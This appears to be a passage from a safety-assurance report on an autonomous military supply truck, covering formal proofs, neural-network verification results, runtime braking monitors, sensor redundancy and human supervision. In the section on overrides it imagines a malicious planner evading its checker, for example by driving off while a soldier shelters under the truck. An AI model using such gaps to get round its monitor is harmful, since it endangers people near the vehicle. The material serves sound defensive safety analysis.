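The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates a failure of the specification. A software function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor reported that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. According to SRI, Boeing first designed MCAS to need a high reading from an accelerometer as well, but later dropped that condition, so one faulty sensor could trigger the function in routine flight. This seems to have happened in both fatal crashes. As far as Rushby could tell, the software behaved as its requirements specified, so a proof that it met them would have succeeded without preventing the crashes.

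In practice, a proof therefore forms the lowest part of a larger argument. Denney, Pai and Pohl (2011), in *Automating the Generation of Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases*, built part of a safety case for NASA's Swift unmanned aircraft. They wrote the upper part by hand, from the whole system down through the autopilot to the code that moves the ailerons, and generated the lowest part automatically from formal proofs about that code. No prover could have derived the handwritten part from the code, because that part concerns hazards and aircraft rather than program text.

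### A proof for every output

Nondeterminism alone is no obstacle to proof. Assessors who test the truck's random planner need runs with many seeds, but in a proof, engineers can treat the planner's output as an unknown that may take any value:

∀*s* ∈ *S*. ∀*u* ∈ *U*. safe(*s*) ⇒ safe(next(*s*, *u*))

Here *s* is the state of the truck and its surroundings, *u* is any command the planner could issue, and "next" gives the state after the monitor passes on or overrides the command. If the truck starts in a safe state, it stays in one, whatever sequence of commands the planner issues. The planner's seed, code and training do not appear in the statement, so the proof would also cover a neural-network planner.

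For braking, a state is safe if the truck can still stop before it reaches anyone. Suppose a governor that the planner cannot override keeps the truck below 5 m/s (18 km/h). The brakes reach full force within 0.4 seconds of a person coming into range. This includes 0.2 seconds for the range sensor to report the person and the 0.2 seconds in the monitor's contract. The brakes then slow the truck at 2.5 m/s² or more.

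The truck covers at most 5 × 0.4 = 2 metres during the delay and at most another 5² / (2 × 2.5) = 5 metres while braking. It therefore stops within 7 metres, whatever acceleration or steering the planner proposes. Steering cannot take the truck farther than this, because a path 7 metres long cannot reach a point more than 7 metres away (ignoring the slight swing of the truck's corners in a turn).

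This calculation assumes the person stands still. The truck keeps moving for 0.4 + 5/2.5 = 2.4 seconds, and in that time a person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 3.6 metres. The monitor therefore has to act when the person is 10.6 metres away. If the developers had set it to 7 metres, the truck would still be moving at 3 m/s when it hit this person, even though their proof contained no mistake. Even at 10.6 metres, the person might walk into the truck after it stops, so the developers can only claim to have proved that the truck is not moving if they touch.

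The proof depends on the assumptions in the table, and the most important is that the truck detects the person at all.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The range sensor detects every person before they are within 10.6 metres | If someone appears from behind a parked vehicle 4 metres ahead, the truck hits them at 3.9 m/s | Sensor trials with people in many postures and kinds of cover |
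| The total delay is at most 0.4 seconds | Each extra 0.1 seconds adds 0.65 metres | Timing tests on the delivered computer and brakes |
| The brakes slow the truck by at least 2.5 m/s² | On mud with a friction coefficient of 0.2, the truck needs 12.8 metres | Brake tests on each surface, with full loads and on slopes |
| The truck stays below 5 m/s | At 20 km/h it needs 12.3 metres | Tests of the governor |
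| People approach at 1.5 m/s or less | For a soldier running at 4 m/s, it needs 16.6 metres | Observation of soldiers near trucks |
| Nothing else can release the brakes | The truck may not stop at all | Inspection of the wiring and software |

Developers can protect against most of these failures by making the vehicle brake earlier, although it will then make more unnecessary stops. Earlier braking does not protect a soldier lying in a rut, hidden from the sensor. Even with the proof, assessors still need trials to provide statistical evidence about detection.

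The proof makes the trials safer. If the other assumptions hold, the truck meets its target of one harmful collision per 7,300 encounters as long as the sensor misses fewer than one person in 7,300. Assessors still need about 22,000 encounters without a miss, but they can run them with a sensor on a parked vehicle, where a miss injures nobody. The results also remain valid when the developers change the planner.

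### How tools verify a neural network

The braking proof does not involve the person detector. Proofs about a neural network are also possible, because a network with frozen parameters is a fixed mathematical function. Many networks consist of nodes that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs, *x*, and output ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*). A node is "active" if *x* is positive, in which case it outputs *x* unchanged, and otherwise it is "inactive" and outputs zero.

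If engineers knew which nodes were active, the network would reduce to linear equations, which computers solve quickly. But *n* nodes have 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 nodes, so verification tools have to reach an answer without checking every combination.

A tiny network illustrates how a tool can prove a property for infinitely many inputs. It has one input *x* between −1 and 1, two nodes *a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, −*x*), and the output *y* = *a* + *b*. The property to prove is that *y* never exceeds 1. The tool first calculates that *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. This range is too loose because *a* and *b* cannot both be 1, so the tool splits the problem into two cases that cover every input. If *x* is positive, *b* is zero and *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is negative or zero, *a* is zero and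 *y* = −*x*, which is also at most 1.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made this kind of proof practical for networks with real uses. The method searches for an input that violates the property. It represents each node by two variables, its values before and after the ReLU, and temporarily allows them to be inconsistent with the ReLU function. It then corrects the inconsistencies one by one, splitting a node into its active and inactive cases only when necessary. Any solution it finds is a counterexample, and if it shows that no solution exists, the property holds for every input in the stated range.

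Katz and colleagues applied the method to 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLU nodes and took inputs such as the speeds and courses of the two aircraft. They proved, among other properties, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and that it never does so if the other aircraft is close and on a collision course.

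These properties were easy to write down because the networks reimplemented a system that already had a specification, and their inputs were physical quantities rather than pixels. The same is not true of most learned components. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, point out that engineers had already built ACAS Xu as a large table that gave an advisory for each set of measurements.

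### What the tools can handle now

In the early work on ACAS Xu, some proofs took days and others never finished. In the 2026 competition reported by Ladner and colleagues, each tool had 116 seconds for each of 186 questions about the same networks. Three tools answered all of them, finding that the property being checked held in 139 cases and failed in 47. Each failure gives the developers a specific input to investigate.

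*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems, and the competition grew to 13 tools and 30 sets in 2026. The table gives some of the 2026 results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which calculates bounds and splits cases much as in the tiny example.

| Network | Properties | Proved | Refuted |
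|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, about 13,000 parameters each | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Cut-down object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Road-sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 45 | 0 | 36 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winning tool handled the largest network easily, partly because some of its properties allowed only one pixel to change. No tool proved anything about the much smaller road-sign classifiers, and most of their properties were false. The object detector most resembles the truck's, but its designers had replaced the main part of a standard detector with a much smaller network, and its input images were only 52 by 52 pixels.

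Eight of the 13 tools also gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and an unfinished newcomer gave 955. On the vision transformers, a tool that had given wrong answers elsewhere reported that all 200 properties held, while the winner reported this for 123. Nobody can tell from the competition whether the other 77 results are right, because the designers had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but an assessor has nothing to check when a tool answers only "holds". Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can verify.

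Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but the truck's computer rounds its results. A detector output slightly above its threshold in the proof may therefore fall slightly below it on the truck. Developers can allow for this by proving that the property holds with a margin larger than the rounding error.

### Small changes of pixels, and people

Most proofs about image networks concern robustness, which means that small changes to a particular picture do not alter the output. For a network *f*, a picture *x* and a limit *ε*, the statement is

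∀*x*′. max*ᵢ* |*x*′*ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ *ε* ⇒ *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*),

where *xᵢ* is the brightness of one pixel in one colour. Everything in this statement is a number or a known function, so a tool can try to prove it.

A colour picture of 52 by 52 pixels has 8,112 brightness values. If such a proof allows each value to stay the same or move one step up or down on the usual scale from 0 to 255, it covers 3⁸¹¹² pictures, a number with nearly 3,900 digits. These pictures all look the same to a person. When the soldier in the picture kneels, many pixels change by far more than one step, and the proof no longer applies.

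"The detector finds every person" would have the form

∀*x*. person(*x*) ⇒ *f*(*x*) = "person",

and nobody can write the function "person" in terms of pixels. If the developers could write it, they could install it in the truck and would not need the detector. They could use a second neural network in its place, but would then prove only that the two networks agree, and both might miss a soldier under a camouflage net.

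Some claims about a network that interprets pictures can be proved if another network generates the pictures. In one competition task, a network generates a picture of what a car's camera would see with another vehicle at a given distance ahead, using four other numbers to vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The competing tools check whether the estimate is close to the true distance for every combination of inputs in a small range. The winning tool proved this in eight of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. Developers could do the same with pictures of soldiers, but the proof would cover only the pictures that the generator can produce. They would need separate evidence that these include everything the camera will see, much as they need evidence that a simulator can reproduce every kind of failure.

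Bloomfield and colleagues go further and see no claim in an autonomous vehicle's safety case that a robustness proof could support. They argue that developers cannot list in advance all the images around which the output should stay constant, and that the usual measure of distance between images matches human perception badly. An attacker can also simply cover a stop sign instead of altering its pixels imperceptibly. Their complaint that the methods worked only on small networks is out of date, but their other objections do not depend on network size.

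Their conclusion is slightly too strong. The truck's developers could use robustness proofs to support the narrow claim that camera noise of one brightness step does not make the detector miss the people in a given set of test pictures. But training a network to make even such narrow proofs possible can reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list classifiers trained this way. One was right on 83.5% of its test pictures, but provably stayed right under changes of two brightness steps on only 66.0%. For a similar network trained to withstand eight steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A detector that provably resists noise but misses more people might make the truck more dangerous.

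### Probabilistic model checking

The braking proof treats every output of the planner as possible, however unlikely. This is too pessimistic when a harmful output is possible but rare, because the property is then false and the developers learn nothing about the risk. In probabilistic model checking, engineers list a system's possible states and the probability of moving from each state to every other, and a program calculates the probability of ever reaching a harmful state.

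Suppose that whenever the truck meets someone, the planner has a probability *m* of choosing a path towards them, and the monitor then has a probability *f* of failing to stop the truck. If the monitor does stop it, the planner chooses again. The probability *p* that the encounter ends in a collision satisfies

*p* = *m*(*f* + (1 − *f*)*p*), so *p* = *mf* / (1 − *m*(1 − *f*)).

With *m* = 0.02 and *f* = 0.001, this gives one collision per 49,000 encounters, well within the target of one per 7,300. A model checker does the same calculation for models with too many states to solve by hand.

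The result is exact for the model, but the developers have to calculate or estimate the model's probabilities. The planner's randomness is the easiest part, because its code determines how it samples paths. For any given scene, engineers can calculate *m* or estimate it by running the planner with many seeds. They have to estimate how often each scene occurs from observation, and *f* from trials of the monitor. The 2,995 successful trials in the monitor's contract support an upper limit of 0.001 on *f* with 95% confidence, so the calculated collision rate deserves no more than 95% confidence. The model also assumes that the monitor is no more likely to fail when the planner has made a mistake.

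Some probabilities may be unknown. Perhaps soldiers sometimes crowd round the truck after it stops, which raises *m* to 0.2, but nobody has recorded how often. Engineers can use a Markov decision process, a model in which some steps have probabilities and others are open choices, to calculate the worst result over all the choices. If soldiers always crowd round, there is one collision per 4,000 encounters and the truck misses its target. If crowding is independent from one attempt to the next, the truck meets the target as long as soldiers crowd round on no more than about 55% of attempts. The developers now know which behaviour to measure and how accurately.

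### Proofs written by AI systems

Formal proof used to be too laborious for most projects. According to 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, 15 people took six years to write a computer-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a major result in algebra. AI systems have since greatly reduced the labour. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) describes how Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents to write a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which includes the Feit–Thompson theorem. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. The agents' version took 24 days and has 43.1 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, reports that Anthropic's Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

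Nobody has to trust the AI systems or read millions of lines to accept these proofs. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) explains that Lean's kernel, the part that accepts or rejects each proof, checked every logical step. AI systems can also write verification tools. Two people built the runner-up in the 2026 neural network competition with Claude in two months, and it gave no wrong answers. Proving a property of the truck's short braking monitor is a small job by comparison, so the work involved is no longer a good reason to leave such a proof out of the safety case.

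However, the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the statement. People still have to decide whether it is the right statement, which is difficult even in mathematics. 韩 describes a team centred on Tsinghua University whose AI system wrote 994,000 lines towards the same classification. Judging whether the formal version was faithful to the original text was one of the main difficulties, and the system passed doubtful cases to people. Axiom had to resolve 34 notable discrepancies with the published record.

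Mathematicians agree on what the classification states, but the truck's developers have not agreed on what "give way to people on foot" means, and their requirements are likely to be incomplete. If they had asked an AI system to prove that a monitor set to 7 metres stops the truck before it reaches a stationary person, Lean would have accepted the proof. To find the mistake, a reviewer would have had to read the statement and notice that it covers only stationary people.

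## Arguments from monitors, fallbacks and redundancy

The braking proof holds whatever commands the planner issues, so it needs no evidence that the planner is safe. Developers can use the same idea without a formal proof by letting a complicated, nondeterministic part drive and adding a simpler part that keeps the vehicle within safe limits. Most of the safety case then concerns the simpler part, which engineers can specify, read and test by established methods.

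The argument works only if staying within the limits is enough for safety, the simpler part detects in time that the vehicle is about to cross them, and it can prevent this with an action called the fallback.

### Doers, checkers and Simplex

Engineers often call the complicated part the doer and the simpler part the checker. In the truck, the planner is the doer and the braking monitor is the checker. They repeat four steps many times a second:

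1. The planner proposes a path and a speed.
2. The monitor checks whether the range sensor reports an object inside the stopping distance.
3. If there is no such object, the monitor lets the command through. If there is one, it overrides the command.
4. After an override, the monitor applies the brakes, which are the truck's fallback. Once the truck has stopped and the way is clear, the planner may propose a new path.

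Simplex is a related design with two complete controllers. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine, and a simpler, verified controller is ready to take over. A switching rule has to hand over control while the simpler controller can still recover. Suppose a neural network is flying a drone that must stay above 50 metres, and the simpler controller needs 20 metres to pull out of a dive. The rule must then switch at 70 metres.

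### The template for Dstl

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of argument templates for Dstl, including one for this kind of design. Their example is a learned sensor, but they expect the template to work for other parts that are hard to verify. It divides the top claim into claims about the learned part, the "guards" that watch it and the recovery actions. A side claim states that the three together have the required safety property. Supporting this side claim takes most of the difficult reasoning.

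The template has three kinds of guard.

| Guard | What it checks | Example for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether conditions suit the learned part | A dust sensor reports that the air is too thick for the camera |
| Health | Whether the learned part is under strain | Small changes to a picture make the detector change its answer |
| Behaviour | Whether inputs and outputs stay within set limits | The planner proposes a speed above the truck's limit |

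The braking monitor is a behaviour guard, the easiest kind to defend because its limit is a measured distance. Health guards are harder to defend. One method changes the parts of a picture that most influenced the detector's answer and counts how often the answer stays the same. A low count shows that the answer is fragile. But the count can also be high when the detector is consistently wrong about an unfamiliar object, such as a soldier under a camouflage net. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore recommend using this method only alongside other guards.

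They also advise against using machine learning in the guards, since developers might then be unable to verify them either. The recovery actions should also be implemented in conventional software. These actions may briefly correct the vehicle's course, reduce its speed, stop it until it can continue, or abandon the mission.

The template depends on finding limits that are both safe and practical. If the truck stopped whenever anything came within 50 metres, it would rarely hit anyone, but it would deliver few supplies.

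### A flight test on a fighter jet

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a safety system of this type on VISTA, an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified for experiments. Their system, Guardrails, enforced limits on altitude, g-forces and the area where the aircraft could fly.

Guardrails needs a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight. It uses a model of the aircraft to predict what would happen if this manoeuvre began immediately, and calculates a safety margin for the aircraft's current state *x*:

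*S*(*x*) = min{ *b*(*x*(*T*)), min *h*(*x*(*t*)) for 0 ≤ *t* ≤ *T* }

Here *x*(*t*) is the predicted state after *t* seconds of the backup manoeuvre. The function *h* measures how far the aircraft is inside its limits, and is negative outside them. The function *b* is zero or more if the aircraft has reached a condition that the manoeuvre can maintain indefinitely. If *S*(*x*) is zero or more, the aircraft can still escape without breaking a limit.

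Many older systems switch abruptly to the backup manoeuvre when they predict danger. For example, one system for fighters rolls the wings level and pulls up when it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground. Guardrails instead blends the pilot's commands with those of the backup manoeuvre. The pilot has full control far from the limits, but the backup manoeuvre gets more weight as the margin shrinks, until it overrides the pilot completely.

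The team flew 14 test scenarios in five flights. A human pilot gave the commands and, in some tests, tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed within the limits every time.

These results are good evidence that the method works on a real aircraft. They provide little information about how often it fails, since 14 successes in 14 independent trials give 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below 19%. No AI system flew the aircraft, but that matters less than it might seem, because Guardrails treats commands from a person and a program alike, and a pilot trying to break a limit is a demanding test.

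The results are harder to apply to the truck. An aircraft's instruments measure altitude and g-force directly, but no instrument on the truck directly measures whether a person is in the way. The truck's range sensor can only detect people from reflections, and may miss someone lying in a rut.

VISTA also has a fallback that the truck lacks. If the aircraft exceeds certain limits, a separate system disconnects the experimental software and gives control to a safety pilot (*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, 2022).

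### What the monitor saves in testing

Suppose the truck's planner makes a dangerous proposal (one that would injure someone if nothing stopped it) once every 100 hours. If the monitor misses one in 1,000 of these proposals, the truck has one harmful collision every 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 hours. The truck meets its target if the planner and the monitor both do slightly better than these rates.

The assessors can quickly check how often the planner makes dangerous proposals. If they record four in 1,000 hours of driving, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below one per 100 hours. Fifty trucks can drive 1,000 hours between them in a few days.

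By the zero-failure rule, the monitor must handle about 3,000 demands without a miss. Dangerous proposals arise only once in 100 hours, so the assessors would have to wait 300,000 hours for 3,000 of them. A trial of the whole truck would take just as long without any claim about the monitor, so dividing the system into two parts has not yet shortened the testing.

The assessors save time by creating demands artificially. On a test track, with a dummy in front of the truck, they can send the monitor a dangerous command every minute and finish in 50 hours. But they have to support two claims instead of one, and the doubts about each add up, so they could aim for 97.5% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. This takes about 3,700 demands without a miss and no more than three dangerous proposals in the 1,000 hours.

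### Artificial demands and real ones

The 50 hours are useful only if the artificial demands resemble those the planner will create in service. A random sample of the truck's encounters with people may not resemble them, because the planner makes most of its dangerous proposals in unusual encounters.

Suppose one person in 1,000 near the truck is lying in a rut. The detector misses half of these people and one in 1,000 of everyone else. The monitor's range sensor also misses half of the people in ruts, but nobody else. If the assessors test the monitor on a random sample of encounters, it will miss one person in 2,000, which is half the allowed rate.

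But the monitor matters only when the planner proposes a dangerous action, which happens here when the detector misses someone. In a million encounters, the detector misses about 1,000 people in the open and 500 in ruts, and the range sensor also misses half of those in ruts. The monitor therefore fails in 250 of the 1,500 cases where it is needed, or one in six, and the truck has about 170 times as many collisions as its target allows.

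To find this out, the assessors need a sample of real dangerous proposals. They could run the planner on recordings from ordinary supply trucks, collect the scenes in which it would have hit someone, and restage those scenes with dummies. As in other trials, many different scenes provide better evidence than many repeats of a few scenes.

### Shared causes of failure

The people in ruts are an example of a common cause, a single condition that makes two parts fail together. The problem would be worse if the monitor used the output of the person detector instead of a range sensor. The monitor could still correct a bad decision by the planner about a person the detector had found, but it would miss anyone the detector missed, and checking the monitor's code would not reveal this.

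Separate sensors reduce the risk that a guard and a learned component will fail together, but they don't remove it. Bloomfield and colleagues list several ways this can still happen, such as when both rely on the same GPS signal or perform poorly in the same situations. They suggest using different types of input and separate computers. If some dependence remains, the developers should state how much and include it in their confidence calculation.

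Coverage can also vary by direction. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) points out that a vehicle may have a sensing capability overall but too little of it in one region. If the truck's range sensor faces forwards, the monitor gives no protection when the truck reverses.

### Overrides and self-reported faults

A monitor has to be simple, so it usually forbids some safe actions. Suppose the truck's monitor treats tall grass as an obstacle and keeps stopping the truck in meadows. The developers may be tempted to let the detector overrule the monitor when the detector outputs high confidence that nobody is there. The truck then stops less often, but if the detector misses a soldier crawling through the grass, it will also cancel the braking that would have saved them.

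Koopman, Kane and Black, in *The Discounted Failure Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, warn against letting the doer override the checker. The doer then becomes critical to safety and needs the same rigorous assurance as the checker, so the developers lose the main benefit of having a checker. Developers can instead accept the unnecessary stops or build a more complicated checker, which takes more work to verify.

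Some designs contain a similar but less visible mistake, in which the checker acts only when the doer reports a fault. The doer may test itself, or send a regular signal, called a heartbeat, to show that it is running. But a timer in the doer's computer may keep sending the heartbeat after most of the software has crashed. A doer that passes all its self-tests may also be working as designed and still be following a bad plan. The truck's monitor avoids this weakness because it checks the distance to objects and does not rely on the planner's reports about itself.

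Koopman, Kane and Black recommend a thought experiment for finding such weaknesses. Reviewers imagine that the doer knows the whole design and is trying to cause as much harm as possible. If the doer could hurt someone while the checker was working correctly, it is critical to safety after all.

The truck would fail this test. A malicious planner could wait until a soldier sheltered under the parked truck and then drive off, because the range sensor faces outwards and would not detect the soldier. It could also brake suddenly in front of another truck. For each case, the developers must either extend the monitor, for example with a sensor under the chassis, or show with other evidence that the planner is very unlikely to act this way. They need to do this even if the planner has no reason to cause harm, because a random planner with an incomplete picture of its surroundings may do so by accident.

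### When there is no safe fallback

Most safety arguments for ground vehicles depend on stopping being safe. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and level flight is safe only while it has fuel and clear space ahead. Near a depot, stopping is usually the right choice for the truck, but under enemy fire it may be the most dangerous option for the truck and for soldiers using it as cover.

The developers could add a second fallback for use under fire, such as continuing at walking pace. The monitor would then have to detect whether the truck was under fire, which is much harder than measuring the distance to an object. If a remote operator made that decision, the safety case would also need evidence about the operator and the radio link.

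Even a suitable fallback can fail if the condition that triggers it also impairs it. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that is designed to stop if its steering control fails. On a slippery road, the steering may fail because the tyres have lost their grip, which also makes the brakes less effective. Assessors should therefore test a fallback in the conditions that are likely to trigger it.

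### False alarms

Unnecessary stops can also undermine the argument by changing how people treat the monitor. If it stops the truck once an hour for grass, dust or blowing rubbish, soldiers will see about 100 needless stops for every useful one, because dangerous proposals come only once in 100 hours. Some may start switching the monitor off when they are in a hurry.

The truck has a harmful collision every 100 hours with the monitor off, compared with every 100,000 hours with it on. If soldiers switch the monitor off for 0.1% of the truck's operating time, or two hours a year, the overall rate of harmful collisions doubles, and at 1% of the time it is 11 times as high.

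False alarms can also cause rear-end collisions. Bloomfield and colleagues list guards that intervene too readily among the defeaters for their template, and recommend analysing the trade-off between false alarms and misses for the whole system. The truck's safety case therefore needs limits on both false alarms and misses, and a log of every hour when the monitor was off.

### Voting

In a redundant design, several parts do the same job and a simple rule combines their outputs, whereas a checker can overrule the doer. Suppose the truck has three sensors, each of which misses 1% of people and raises a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes. If the sensors fail independently, the combined miss and false alarm rates depend on how many sensors must detect a person before the truck brakes.

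| Sensors needed to brake | People missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 34 |
| Two of three | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |
| All three | 1 in 34 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Requiring two of three sensors to agree is a common compromise because it reduces both kinds of error. It also appears to reduce the testing needed. Assessors need about 10,000 encounters without a miss to show directly that the combination misses fewer than one person in 3,400, but only 299 to show that a single sensor misses fewer than 1%.

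All these figures assume that the sensors' errors are independent. If the three sensors always missed the same people, the combination would miss 1% of people under every rule, the same as a single sensor.

### Programs written by separate teams

Engineers have known about this problem for decades from work on conventional software. In multiversion programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) examines whether this method can justify claims of very low failure rates.

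They considered three programs that each fail once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two fail on the same run is about

3*p*² = 3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹².

At one run per second, that is about one system failure per 100 million hours. Without independence, the individual failure rates show only that the probability of failure in an hour is between zero and about 1%.

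Engineers can reasonably assume that electronic parts wear out independently if they give the parts separate power supplies and shield them from each other. But programming errors come from human reasoning, and separate teams may misunderstand the same difficult part of a specification. Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of a program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of the inputs. They failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the researchers rejected independence with 99% confidence.

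A successful test would not have established independence for more reliable programs. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once per 100,000 hours, with two of them failing together once per 10 million hours. Engineers could test them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

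### Neural networks that make the same mistakes

Developers might hope that neural networks with different designs and training data fail more independently than programs written by people. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, tested this with pairs of small image classifiers. They measured the correlation *ρ* between the networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both networks always fail on the same images.

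When both networks learned from the same pictures, the correlation was about 0.71 for handwritten letters and 0.74 for small colour photographs. Training them on separate pictures reduced it to about 0.58 and 0.65. Changing the network design or the starting values had almost no effect. The team could train the networks to have an average correlation of zero, but the individual networks were then less accurate.

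If each network fails with a small probability *p*, the probability that both fail is approximately

P(both fail) ≈ *ρp* + *p*².

With *p* = 1% and no correlation, both networks fail on one picture in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.6, they fail together on about one in 165, so the second network helps little. Even a correlation of 0.01 limits the reduction in test data to about a factor of 100, however reliable the networks are.

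Gottschalk and colleagues also calculated that showing the correlation is low enough for the full saving would take developers about as much data as testing the whole system directly, which cancels the benefit.

The experiments used simple pictures and networks with high error rates, so the figure of 0.6 may not apply to the truck. Networks that use different kinds of sensor should also be less correlated than two that share a camera. The team imitated different sensors by showing networks the same three-dimensional digits from different directions. This reduced the correlation more than the other methods did, but not enough for the full saving.

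### BMW's hundredfold saving

Werling and colleagues describe the safety framework for BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives a car in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They argue that redundancy can make validation practical. In their example, the car has a camera, a lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and a radar, and it brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of the three detect one.

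In the example, engineers record 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, and the sensors miss zero, one and two of them. To allow for the small sample, the engineers add one to each number of misses and two to the number of encounters, which gives miss probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

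The engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure, 100 times as many, to get the same estimate by testing the three sensors as a single unit. The difference grows as the target becomes stricter. In another example, the car must fail in no more than one in two million encounters with a vehicle that partly blocks its lane. Testing the whole system would take about two million trials. Three independent sensors would each need a miss rate of about one in 2,500, so about 2,500 trials would be enough, or 1/800 as many.

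The arithmetic is right, but the 1,000 encounters provide almost no evidence for independence. If each pair of sensors had a correlation of just 0.01, the probability that two sensors miss the same pedestrian would be between three and six times the estimate. Yet the engineers would have less than a 7% chance of seeing even one such case in 1,000 encounters, so their data would probably look the same whether or not the sensors were independent.

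Werling and colleagues start by assuming independence in a simplified example. In their framework, the developers train the sensors' networks on separate data, look for conditions that affect several sensors, and include these conditions in the risk calculation. They mention that radar and lidar can both have trouble distinguishing a stationary object from its background, and that rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and makes the road slippery.

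Suppose, for example, that two of the truck's sensors each miss one person in 1,000 in clear air and one in 20 in dust, and that 2% of encounters happen in dust. Each sensor then misses about one person in 500 overall. If the assessors multiply these overall rates, they will conclude that both sensors miss the same person once in 255,000 encounters. If they instead multiply the rates separately for clear air and dust, then average over all encounters, they will get once in about 20,000, which is 13 times as often.

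The second calculation is better, but it includes only identified common causes and still assumes independence within each condition. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the remaining dependence is hard to estimate because failures are rare. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a similar problem with redundancy in general. Developers can set a separate test target for each sensor, but they have to verify independence or model the dependence, and it may be hard to determine how much confidence in the whole system the separate tests justify.

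The truck's developers have an easier option because their target is much less strict than the ones Butler and Finelli considered. They can mount the camera and the range sensor on the same vehicle and count how often both miss the same person in the same encounter. This takes more encounters than testing each sensor separately, but the count includes the effects of every common cause present in those encounters, even those nobody had thought of.

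## Arguments from human supervision

Developers can also use a person as the backup. Suppose the army gives each truck a remote supervisor, who watches its camera feed from the depot and can apply its brakes by radio. The developers then argue in the safety case that if the truck does something dangerous, the supervisor will notice and correct it.

Arguments from human supervision are attractive because people recognise things that are missing from a detector's training data, such as a soldier under a camouflage net. But such an argument combines five claims, and it fails if any of them is false.

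| Claim | How assessors can test it | How it could fail on the truck |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor sees the problem | Stage events and track the supervisor's eyes | A soldier in a rut is a few dark pixels on the screen |
| The supervisor understands it | Pause the scene and ask what the truck will do next | The supervisor assumes that the truck has detected the soldier |
| There is enough time | Compare response times with the distance available | Someone steps out 10 metres ahead |
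| The control works | Press the button at long range, behind hills and under jamming | The radio link drops out |
| The supervisor acts correctly | Record what supervisors do in staged events | The supervisor stops the truck under enemy fire |

Suppose each claim holds 95% of the time when the ones before it hold. All five then hold in 0.95⁵, or 77%, of dangerous situations. If the planner makes a dangerous proposal every 100 hours and the truck has no braking monitor, this supervisor reduces harmful collisions to one every 440 hours. To meet the truck's target of one per 100,000 hours, the supervisor could miss only one dangerous proposal in 1,000.

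### How much time the supervisor has

At 5 m/s, the truck reaches a person standing 10 metres ahead in 2 seconds. It needs 5 metres to brake, so its brakes must be at full force within 1 second, and they take 0.2 seconds to get there. If the radio link delays the picture and the command by 0.1 seconds each, the supervisor has 0.6 seconds to see the person, understand the danger and press the button.

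Even alert drivers are slower than this. *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (Green, 2000) reviews braking experiments and estimates that drivers need at least 0.7 seconds to react when they expect to brake, and about 1.5 seconds when something surprises them.

People supervising an automated vehicle usually take longer. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The median time was 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds if the drivers were reading, and the slowest response took more than 25 seconds.

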